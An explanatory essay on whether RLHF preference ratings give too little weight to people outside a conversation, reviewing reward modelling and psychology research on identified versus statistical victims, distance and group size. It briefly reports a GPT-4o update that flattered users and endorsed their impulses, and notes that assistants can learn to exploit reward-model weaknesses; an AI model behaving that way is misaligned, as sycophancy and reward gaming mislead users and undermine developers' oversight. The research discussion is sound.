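# Do human ratings of AI responses undercount harm to people outside the conversation?

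## How do human ratings train an AI assistant, and whose interests do they record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two or more responses to the same request and says which is better. The developer collects many thousands of these judgements and trains the model to write responses that people would rate highly. OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it to build Claude.

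A rater is a person who compares or scores responses, either for pay or as a user of the assistant, and each judgement is a preference rating. Raters mostly judge a response from the point of view of the person who asked. But responses also affect people outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a letter the assistant drafts, or the tenants of a landlord who asks for advice on raising the rent. A third party is anyone affected by a response other than the user and the company that makes or deploys the assistant. If raters give third parties too little weight, an assistant trained on their ratings may do the same.

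### A table on Saturday

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant how to be sure of getting a restaurant table on Saturday. Response A advises booking at five restaurants and cancelling four of the bookings that day. Response B advises booking at one restaurant and joining a waiting list.

Response A is legal and serves the user well, since five bookings give more certainty than one and let the user choose a restaurant at the last moment. But it harms other people. Four restaurants have to refill a table within hours or leave it empty, and other diners who looked for a table that week may have found none. None of these people sees the conversation. Someone could list the four restaurants afterwards, but not the diners who gave up. A diffuse harm is one like this, which is spread over many third parties and is small for each but possibly large in total.

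People could disagree about which response is better. Some would call A inconsiderate, and others would say that restaurants expect cancellations and can ask for deposits.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

Language models start by learning to predict the next word of a vast body of text, and developers then usually fine-tune them on good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers go further. Good answers cost a lot to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single answer is the correct one. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Hence the following steps:

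1. The developer takes a prompt, such as the request for a table on Saturday.
2. The model writes two or more responses.
3. A rater reads them and picks the better one, or ranks them all.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the collected choices. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, a prediction of how highly raters would rate that response.
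5. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair counts as a choice of one response over the other.

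To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B given x. The reward r(x, A) is the number the reward model gives A as an answer to x, and r(x, B) is the same for B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

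The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a high reward does not mean that a response does good in absolute terms. Raters' choices are also relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown. If one response advises five bookings and the other advises four, a rater who objects to multiple bookings cannot express that objection by choosing either one.

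A single score also doesn't record the rater's reasons. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the rater's own psychology and culture. A rater who worries about the other diners but still picks A contributes the same data point as a rater who never thought of them.

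Individual choices are noisy. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Such random errors do limited damage because they tend to cancel out when a developer fits one reward model to tens of thousands of choices. A bias that most raters share would remain. If most of them overlook the other diners, the reward model will tend to score A above B, and collecting more ratings from the same people will not correct this.

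In the last step, developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting far from its earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the assistant can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Some developers also rely on raters' choices but train the assistant on them directly, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

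### Who does the rating

Hired raters made the choices used to train the early assistants. OpenAI engaged about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, and screened them partly for their ability to recognise sensitive or harmful content. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowd workers at one stage accounted for about 80% of the data (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Companies still pay for this work, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection".

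Users also rate responses. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked for a choice, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each answer. Companies may train on these clicks or only use them to compare models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that training for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both human-preference data and users' interactions with the model among its training data. Unlike a hired rater, the user who wants a table on Saturday has a stake in the answer. The restaurants and the disappointed diners do too, but they can't rate it.

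An AI judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person. Coyne (2026) writes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that AI judges are much cheaper than human raters and, in initial studies, worked about as well or better on benchmarks. In a version called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to the responses. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much the latest assistants depend on human ratings and how much on AI ratings. This matters for any argument from human psychology, because human biases reach an AI judge only indirectly, through the text and ratings it learned from or the instructions people give it.

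### Which question the rater answers

The questions "Which response is more helpful to the person asking?" and "Which response is better overall?" have the same answer for most requests, but they may have different answers in the restaurant case. Response A is probably more helpful to the person asking. A rater judging which response is better overall can also consider the restaurants and the other diners, and might then choose B.

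Early projects strongly emphasized helpfulness. For the InstructGPT training data, OpenAI told raters to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. Most of the requests came from strangers, so raters also had to infer what the user had intended. Bai and colleagues had each rater act as the user, writing a request and picking the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. Judgements of harm went into a separate dataset. Researchers still often ask raters to judge from the user's standpoint. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive, which suits a study of how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone.

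To evaluate the finished InstructGPT, OpenAI reversed its priorities and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. Its definition of harm covered people, property, the environment and institutions. But the detailed rules might still favour response A, because raters were to prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. A rater could easily apply that rule to the five restaurant bookings, since the harm to each restaurant is slight. For borderline cases, OpenAI put raters back in the user's place by telling them to ask which response they would "rather receive" from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

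Asking which response is better "overall" also leaves open whose point of view to take. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes prompts that give an AI judge different viewpoints, including those of a technical specialist and a safety and privacy advocate. The everyday user, whose viewpoint gets four times the usual weight, decides which response is better overall "from the perspective of a regular person". That person could be the user with five bookings for Saturday night or someone outside the conversation who cannot find a table.

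Coyne traces such ambiguities to a disagreement about what raters are for. They may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. In the restaurant case, the first role suggests asking which answer the company would want, the second whether most people would consider A harmful, and the third whether an assistant should give this advice at all. Coyne argues that vague instructions leave raters to pick a role themselves, so the data mix answers to different questions. Lambert lists a related open problem, whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

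Ouyang and colleagues said InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They acknowledged a "broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected", and said they were not claiming to have found the right source of preferences. The raters could not see where a given response would end up. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say the organisation building an application is accountable for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

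### The argument in four links

The case for thinking that ratings undercount harm to outsiders is a chain of four claims:

1. People discount harm to victims who are absent, who are numerous, or whom they know only as a statistic.
2. Raters do the same when they compare AI responses.
3. An assistant that learns from their ratings inherits the discount.
4. A changed rating procedure could correct it.

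The claim about people in general comes from psychology. Psychologists distinguish an identified victim, a particular person already known to be harmed or in need, from statistical victims, who are known only as part of a number or a probability. The diners who found no table are statistical victims, and there may be many of them.

An analogy isn't enough to extend the claim to raters, because comparing two texts is a different activity from deciding whether to help a stranger, and a rater may have pages of instructions to follow. Those instructions could also explain the same data. A rater who picks A after being told to reward helpfulness to the user has answered correctly and may not have discounted anybody, since the question didn't cover the other diners. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the question is too narrow, the developer can ask a wider one. If raters themselves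 give little weight to distant people, they will still do so when asked "which is better overall?"

The Bradley–Terry formula gives some reason to expect an assistant to pick up its raters' biases, because a reward model fitted to their choices will reproduce whatever consistently influenced them. But developers use other signals besides ratings. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and Anthropic also trains Claude towards a written constitution. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that a bias in ratings can affect an assistant despite these other signals. The new model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early view was that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal that kept this in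 check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the clicks contributed. The harm that worried the company also fell chiefly on users, rather than on people outside the conversation.

To correct the ratings, developers could instruct raters to consider third parties, collect separate judgements of harm, or have a person or a model judge each response from the viewpoint of someone it affects. These changes are corrections only if the present ratings are mistaken. That has to be argued separately, because a travel agent or a lawyer also puts the client first, and few people consider that a bias.

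## Do people help identified or nearby victims more than statistical or distant ones?

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, strangers will send many small donations to save her. But if the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few people will grieve or give money. The girl is an identified victim, and the hospital patients are statistical victims. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims in equal need.

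Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, quote Schelling's passage and add the real case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein write that similar sums spent on preventive health care could save hundreds of children.

The first step in the argument about raters depends partly on the claim that people help identified victims more than statistical ones, and partly on the claim that people care less about those who are distant in space, time or social connection. Researchers have since retested both claims with much larger samples, and many of the early results did not replicate.

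### Four possible causes

An identified victim differs from a statistical one in several ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein separated four of them:

- Vividness. News reports give a victim's age, job and family and show a photograph, while a statistic has no face.
- Certainty. The girl will die without help. The hospital deaths are only probable, and nobody knows how many there would be.
- Share of the reference group. Saving the girl saves everyone in danger, one out of one. Saving ten hospital patients helps a tiny fraction of the people in Massachusetts.
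- Timing. People usually decide about an identified victim after the accident, and about statistical victims beforehand.

In the first study, 127 students and shoppers judged pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these respects. The pair that varied the share of at-risk people saved described a traffic-safety programme that would save 25 lives a year. In one version, 25 people die each year at a particular road interchange and the programme saves them all. In the other, it saves 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on American roads. Of the 86 people who rated the two versions separately, 44 rated the interchange programme as more important, 13 rated the national programme as more important, and 29 rated them equally. Another 41 people compared the versions directly, and 21 of them chose the interchange programme while 3 chose the national one. The preference therefore held even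 when people could see that both programmes saved the same number of lives.

The other differences mattered less. Only 8 of the 86 people put a young secretary on her way to visit her parents above an anonymous accident victim, and 13 did the reverse. Deaths that were certain worried people more than deaths that were probable when they rated the scenarios separately, but not when they compared the scenarios directly. When the scenarios differed in timing, people slightly favoured prevention over rescue, the opposite of the prediction.

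In a second study, Jenni and Loewenstein questioned 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. Each imagined being a hospital administrator who turns down a request, after which a child dies of lead poisoning. In some versions the request was for an experimental treatment for a child already in hospital, and in others it was for a screening programme for the whole community. Either measure had a 0.1% chance of saving a life. People felt more responsible for the child in hospital, which is the identifiable victim effect. When the researchers varied the four causes one at a time, only the share of the group seemed to matter, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. Adding a photograph of a victim did not make people care more.

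Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the whole effect might come from the share of the group that can be helped. They conceded that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may simply sound more effective or more believable. Later evidence that the share matters is strong. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, asked people to rate a medical project from 0 to 100. A project that could treat all six patients in need scored 79 on average, and one that could treat six out of a hundred scored 44.

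The share of a group that is harmed is hard to defend as a principle for setting priorities, because whoever describes the harm can choose the group. A diner who finds no table on Saturday can be counted as one of a handful of people who wanted that restaurant, or as one of many thousands who went out to eat in the city that night.

### The experiments that made the effect famous

When an experiment shows donors a child's name and photograph, they may respond to something about that particular child rather than to the fact that the child is identified. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by identifying recipients only by a number that revealed nothing about them. University students each received $10 in tokens, then drew cards that determined which half kept the money and which half lost it. Each student who kept the $10 could give some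 of it to one who had lost. Some givers drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards. About the same proportion gave nothing in both conditions, so the difference came from how much the others gave.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea on 234 people in shopping centres, an airport and other public places in Pittsburgh. Each earned $5 for filling in a survey and received a letter asking for a donation to build a house for a needy family. The letter described four families without naming them. Some people read that the charity had already chosen which family would move in, and others that it would choose later. Neither group learned which family it was. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had already been chosen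 and $2.33 when it hadn't, and the share who gave anything was 70% compared with 57%. Both results were right at the conventional threshold of p = 0.05, so they are rather weak evidence on their own.

In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested whether identifying victims also increases help for a group. Students read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug to survive. Some students also saw the children's names, ages and photographs. These students offered more for one child than for eight, while the others offered similar amounts for one and for eight. Kogut and Ritov reported a similar pattern with hypothetical and real money.

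Compassion fade is the idea that sympathy and help decline as the number of victims grows. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) reviews this work and describes an experiment in which donations fell when the number of victims rose from one child to two. The drop was smaller when the two children were related.

The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), which reports four studies on a university campus in Pennsylvania. In each, people earned $5 in one-dollar bills and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of a little girl. Others read facts about hunger in Africa, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

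In the first study, half of the 121 participants were first given a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, participants gave an average of $2.83 for the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap by reducing donations for the girl to $1.36, while donations for the statistical victims changed little, to $1.26.

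Small and colleagues worried that participants had taken "people give more to identifiable victims" as a hint that people give these victims too much. So in the second study, all 99 participants received the lesson, but half read that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the average donations in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43.

Instead of teaching the lesson, the third study showed some participants the girl and the statistics together. Among its 159 participants, those who saw both gave an average of $1.43, compared with $2.38 for those who saw only the girl and $1.14 for those who saw only the statistics. In the fourth study, 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Donations for the girl averaged $2.34 after the questions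 about feelings and $1.19 after the arithmetic. Donations in response to the statistics averaged about $1.50 after either set of questions.

Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for statistical victims. Their measurements of feeling only partly support this. In the first study, people who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who saw the statistics, although feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who saw her without the lesson. The researchers also allowed that careful thought might increase help for some victims, such as the needy in other countries, for whom people often feel little immediate sympathy.

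The researchers were careful to define the mistake as inconsistency, since there is no correct amount to donate. Their results show that people treat one child and millions inconsistently, but not that they give too much to the one or too little to the millions. Anyone who says that raters *undercount* harm to people outside the conversation needs a standard for how much that harm should count, and these experiments do not provide one.

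### What happened when others repeated them

Psychologists often compare studies using d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If d is zero, half of one group will typically exceed the other's average, and if d is 0.10, about 54% of the higher-scoring group will. A correlation (r) of 0.05 corresponds to a d of about 0.10.

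In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect. The average advantage for identified victims was about d = 0.10. Most of the early experiments had 20 to 60 people in each condition, too few to detect a difference that small. The experiments with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

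Even the average correlation of 0.10 is probably too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and a small experiment can produce a striking result by chance. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) re-analysed Lee and Feeley's collection with methods that correct for this publication bias. The average correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

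Maier and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the girl and the statistics, using hypothetical donations. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.3%. Since the girl attracted no extra donations, the replication could not confirm that a lesson removes them.

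Another team repeated the experiment with one sick child or eight. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 responses. Participants imagined having $5 to give and offered about $3 on average, whether they read about one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and photographs. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered the maximum. In the original study, students could name any amount.

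Hart and colleagues thought that the appeals for the girl and for the statistical victims differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. The girl's appeal had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points without a photograph or that explanation, and it covered adults as well as children. They rewrote the appeals so that the wording differed only in whether it named one girl, Rokia, or referred to girls across Kenya. They paired each text with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Among 1,085 Americans, neither the number of victims nor the picture affected donations, feelings, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid.

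In an earlier study of 924 Americans, the same researchers compared responses to one poor single mother, five such mothers, statistics about millions of them, and statistics combined with one mother. The number of mothers again made no significant difference to any measure. Hart and colleagues warn that their studies could reliably detect only effects at least about twice as large as the one Lee and Feeley reported, so they could have missed a tiny advantage for a single victim.

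The use of hypothetical money can explain at most part of the difference between the original studies and the replications. Small and colleagues gave each person five real dollar bills. Hart and colleagues asked people how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it, and the other two replications used imaginary money. Imaginary money is easy to give away, which may blur differences that a real sacrifice would reveal. But Kogut and Ritov had found their effect with hypothetical donations too, so the switch to hypothetical money cannot explain why that result disappeared. Real money does not reliably produce the effect either. Hart and colleagues cite a study by Lesner and Rasmussen in which letters asking for real donations did equally well with an identifiable victim and with statistics.

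Raters comparing two chatbot answers give up nothing whichever one they pick. In this respect, rating is closer to the hypothetical experiments, where the effect is weakest, than to the experiments with cash.

Erlandsson recently did find an effect on ratings, in studies that asked people to rate hypothetical medical projects and divide a budget between them. In two studies, a project for three identified patients scored 8 to 10 points higher out of 100 than a project for three unidentified patients, even though each person rated only one project. That difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, far more than the replications would suggest. Yet people set aside about the same share of the budget for both. When people chose between a project for one identified patient and a project for three unidentified ones, only 13% chose the single patient. Identification may make an option somewhat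 more attractive without making people willing to save fewer lives for it.

### Does distance make people think more abstractly?

Psychological distance is a second possible reason for neglecting third parties. The leading account of it is psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, which holds that people think about nearby things concretely and distant things abstractly. For example, people might think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. The theory applies to distance in time, space, social closeness and likelihood, with improbable events counting as more distant than probable ones.

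The user's request is concrete and in front of the rater, while the diners who will find no table on Saturday are distant in all four ways: they are elsewhere, unknown, in the future and only probably affected. If this idea applies to raters, the distance would first lead the rater to think of the diners abstractly, and the rater would then give the abstract harm less weight than the concrete benefit.

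*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants completed a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". If the theory is right, people should choose the abstract description more often when they imagine the activity as distant. A positive d in the table means they did.

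| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | d in the original study | d in the 78 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Moving to a home just outside their own city, or to one near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend move house, where the friend had a 95% or a 5% chance of getting the job that required the move | no comparable original | 0.03 |
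| Social closeness | A person similar to them, or a dissimilar one, doing the activities | no comparable original | −0.27 |

The original experiment on time had 32 participants, and the one on space had 68. In the repeat of the experiment on time, people who imagined next year chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.1. A study would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, while the typical earlier study had 70. In a separate check, participants rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, and the other three contrasts were even stronger, so a failure to convey the distances does not explain the result.

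In the test of social closeness, people described the activities of a similar person more abstractly than those of a dissimilar one, a significant effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The questionnaire itself probably caused this, because its abstract descriptions tend to sound more favourable ("securing the house" sounds better than "putting a key in the lock") and people may prefer favourable descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for favourability, the effect fell to almost zero (d = 0.006).

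Calderon and colleagues published the journal version of their study in 2026, calling the findings "a critical challenge" for the theory. Defenders of the theory replied in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which accepts that the replication failed but points to other evidence for the effect, including recent preregistered studies with large samples. One questionnaire is a narrow basis for judging a theory that hundreds of experiments have explored with many measures. However, Calderon and colleagues had tried to validate five such measures for use on a computer, and only this questionnaire had worked.

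*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported a broader test that also found little support for the theory. Researchers repeated 20 randomly selected published experiments, each with two and a half times the original number of participants, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10.

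Claims about raters should therefore not depend on the assumption that distance makes people think abstractly. But people could still give less to distant others for another reason, such as feeling obligated to their own family or country. Neither the 78-laboratory study nor its questionnaire measured help.

### Do people give less to distant others?

The evidence here is better, although the answer depends on how researchers ask. Erlandsson ran ten studies with 9,187 people, and three of the studies varied how close the patients were. Some participants read about one medical project and rated it from 0 to 100. Others saw two projects and had to choose one. In some of these choices, both projects could treat the same number of patients, and in others, the project for the closer patients could treat fewer.

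| Closer and more distant patients | Average ratings when people saw one project | Chose the closer patients, equal numbers | Chose the closer patients when fewer of them could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives or strangers | 73 and 63 | 86% | 70% (1 relative against 3 strangers) |
| Americans or Poles, judged by Americans | 70 and 72 | 85% | 47% (4 Americans against 6 Poles) |
| Patients now or in one year | 73 and 70 | 99% | 80% (4 now against 6 in a year) |

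When people saw one project at a time, they favoured relatives but gave similar ratings to compatriots and foreigners, and to present and future patients. People favoured compatriots and present patients only when they saw both projects side by side. Another group rated both projects and divided a budget between them, without having to choose one. When the projects could treat equal numbers, this group rated treatment now at 81 and treatment in a year at 58, and gave the present patients 77% of the budget. It gave the Americans 57% of the budget and the Poles 43%, a milder preference than the forced choices suggest.

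The last column can be used to estimate roughly how much weight people gave each patient. People split almost evenly between four American patients and six Polish ones, so if they were weighing lives by nationality, the typical person gave a Polish patient about two-thirds (4/6) of the weight of an American one. By the same reasoning, the typical person gave a stranger less than a third of the weight of a relative, and a patient next year less than two-thirds of the weight of a patient today.

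These figures depend on how the question was asked. The participants who divided a budget split it almost equally between the four Americans and the six Poles, and they rated the project for the six Poles higher. A forced choice probably exaggerates preferences, because someone who is nearly indifferent still has to pick a side and may use nationality to decide. There are also good reasons to treat current patients first, since people who fall ill next year may get help from another source by then.

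In two of the replications described above, Americans favored people in their own country on some measures. In the repeat of the experiment with the sick children, Americans offered somewhat less when the children were Russian than when they were American (d = 0.24). In the study of single mothers by Hart and colleagues, Americans reported stronger feelings for mothers in the United States than for mothers in Kenya. They were also more willing to volunteer and much more supportive of government help, but the amount they would donate did not differ significantly. The gap in support for government help could also exist because many people believe that a government owes more to its own residents, whatever they feel about Kenyans.

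Experiments on social discounting measure how generosity falls with social distance in a more graded way. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin introduced the usual procedure in 2006. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then make a series of choices between money for themselves and money for the person at a given place on the list. The amount they will give up falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and a hyperbola fits it well:

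$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

Here N is the person's place on the list, and v is the amount the participant would give up for that person. V is the amount they would give up for someone at no distance, and k sets how steeply the amount falls as N rises. If V is $80 and k is 0.05, the participant would give up about $76 for the closest person on the list (80/1.05), $53 for the tenth (80/1.5) and $13 for the hundredth (80/6).

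Laboratory studies in several countries have found that generosity declines with social distance, but this pattern may not be universal. Tiokhin and colleagues (2019) adapted the procedure for communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where money was scarce and many people could not read. The team found no independent effect of social distance on generosity there, but did find one among Americans.

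### What carries over to raters

The evidence on distance applies most directly to users who rate their own conversations. When a user who wants a table on Saturday rates advice to book five restaurants, they are choosing between a benefit to themselves and harm to strangers, which is close to the choice in a social-discounting experiment. Strangers would come after the hundredth acquaintance on the experiment's list, where generosity is lowest. If the user gives the advice a thumbs-up, self-interest is enough to explain it without a theory about identified victims or abstract thought.

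To a hired rater, though, the user is a stranger too, so social distance gives the rater no obvious reason to favor the user over the restaurant owner or the other diners. The rater might still favor the user as the only person whose words they have read. That would be an identifiable victim effect, like the one expected to favor the girl in the photograph over the millions in the statistics, and in the best experiments this effect is close to zero. The main reason not to dismiss it entirely is that Erlandsson found higher ratings for identified patients.

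Nationality could matter more for hired raters. Most of the people who rated responses for InstructGPT lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, while a response can affect people anywhere. Erlandsson's results suggest that raters might favour their compatriots if a comparison made them choose between compatriots and foreigners, but few comparisons do. A rater usually sees two pieces of advice for one user, and neither mentions who else it will affect, so the rater could overlook people outside the conversation without ever considering them. A reminder might correct that oversight, but it would not change the mind of a rater who had considered those people and judged them less important.

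Nearly all of these experiments also ask people to relieve a need they did not cause, whereas a rater who approves of the five bookings endorses an action that harms others. Many people object more strongly to causing harm than to withholding help, so raters might give outsiders more weight than donors do. Donation experiments can't settle this or measure what share of the harm to the diners a rater would count.

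In the failed replications, the Americans offered about $3 for one sick child and about $3 for eight. They did not favour the single child, but they offered almost nothing extra for the other seven.

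## Do people overlook costs spread thinly over many others?

Group-size insensitivity means giving a large group of affected people about the same total weight as a small one, as when people offer no more to help eight sick children than to help one. A rater with the same habit could feel for a restaurant owner with an empty table and still give four such owners no more weight than one.

That is only one reason why a rater might pick response A, the advice to book five tables. There are at least three:

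1. It doesn't occur to the rater that the advice affects anyone but the user.
2. The rater thinks of the restaurants and the other diners, but considers each loss too small to matter.
3. The rater agrees that each loss matters, but gives the whole group little more weight than one member of it.

These causes call for different remedies. A rater who dismisses each small loss may need to see the total as well as a reminder, while a rater who gives little weight to the size of a group might ignore both. Researchers can tell these causes apart by varying the number of people affected, the size of each person's loss, and what participants can see.

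### A game with one receiver and many payers

*One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) studies choices that help one or two people at the expense of a group. A "decider" chooses how much of a good to provide. The good benefits the decider, a "receiver" or both, and every unit takes money from each of several "payers". There were 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers in the published study, and 1, 3, 6 or 40 in an earlier version described in *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014).

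The earlier version involved 383 students at the University of Munich. If the decider provides x units, from 0 to 10, the players end up with these amounts in tokens:

- the decider has 15 + ax
- the receiver has 5 + bx
- each payer has 15 − cx

The values of a, b and c differ from game to game. Each student chose as the decider in 12 games, all with the same number of payers. Afterwards the researchers randomly drew one game to pay out and each student's role in it. A token was worth €0.50. While choosing, students could see how much they, the receiver, each payer and the group as a whole would end up with.

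A hired rater gains nothing from the response they pick, so the most relevant games are those in which the decider also gains nothing (a = 0). In every row below, the receiver gains one token per unit.

| Number of payers | Cost per unit to each payer | Total cost per unit | Average units provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.27 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.32 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 3.40 |
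| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.91 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 6.30 |

With one payer, each unit moves a token from the richer payer to the poorer receiver. Five units leave both with 10 tokens, and the average choice was almost exactly five. With three payers, students provided about a third less, and adding more payers beyond three made no difference. With 40 payers, the average decider gave the receiver €1.70 at a cost of €1.70 to every payer, or €68 in all, even though the decider could have provided nothing without losing any money.

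Deciders who also gained a token per unit chose to provide more, but the pattern was similar. They provided 7.6 units with one payer, 5.9 with three, 5.8 with six and 5.7 with 40. Self-interest raised the amount, but it does not explain why deciders provided almost as much when 40 people paid as when three did.

The students could see that the payers existed, so they probably didn't overlook them. The losses weren't trivial either, since 3.4 tokens is almost a quarter of a payer's money. Comparing three payers with 40 therefore comes close to isolating the low weight people give to group size. However, each student saw only one group size, and Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the number didn't stand out.

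The last two rows of the table are relevant to the belief that small losses don't matter. When each of 40 payers lost a tenth of a token per unit, students provided nearly twice as much as when each lost a whole token. Two further games kept the total cost at 1.5 tokens per unit and divided it among more people. In one, students provided 5.0 units when a single payer bore the whole cost, 5.8 when three payers shared it and 6.4 when six did. The decider gained a little in these games, which the researchers left out of their main analysis.

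### Carelessness or fairness?

A concern for fairness could produce some of the same choices. The receiver starts with a third of what everyone else has. If each payer loses a token per unit, a decider who cares most about the poorest person should provide five units whether there is one payer or 40. Spreading a cost more thinly also makes it easier to help the receiver without making any payer poor.

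Schumacher and colleagues sorted the students by how they behaved in other games, where deciders gave up their own tokens for the receiver. About 61% acted mostly selfishly, 32% mostly favoured the poorest player and 8% mostly maximised the group's total. When deciders had nothing to gain, students who favoured the poorest provided 5.0 units with one payer and 4.6 with 40. This is close to what their principle requires, not an oversight. In a survey by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, which Schumacher and colleagues cite, about half of the respondents said that a poor person should not lose £1 to give £100 to each of any number of rich people.

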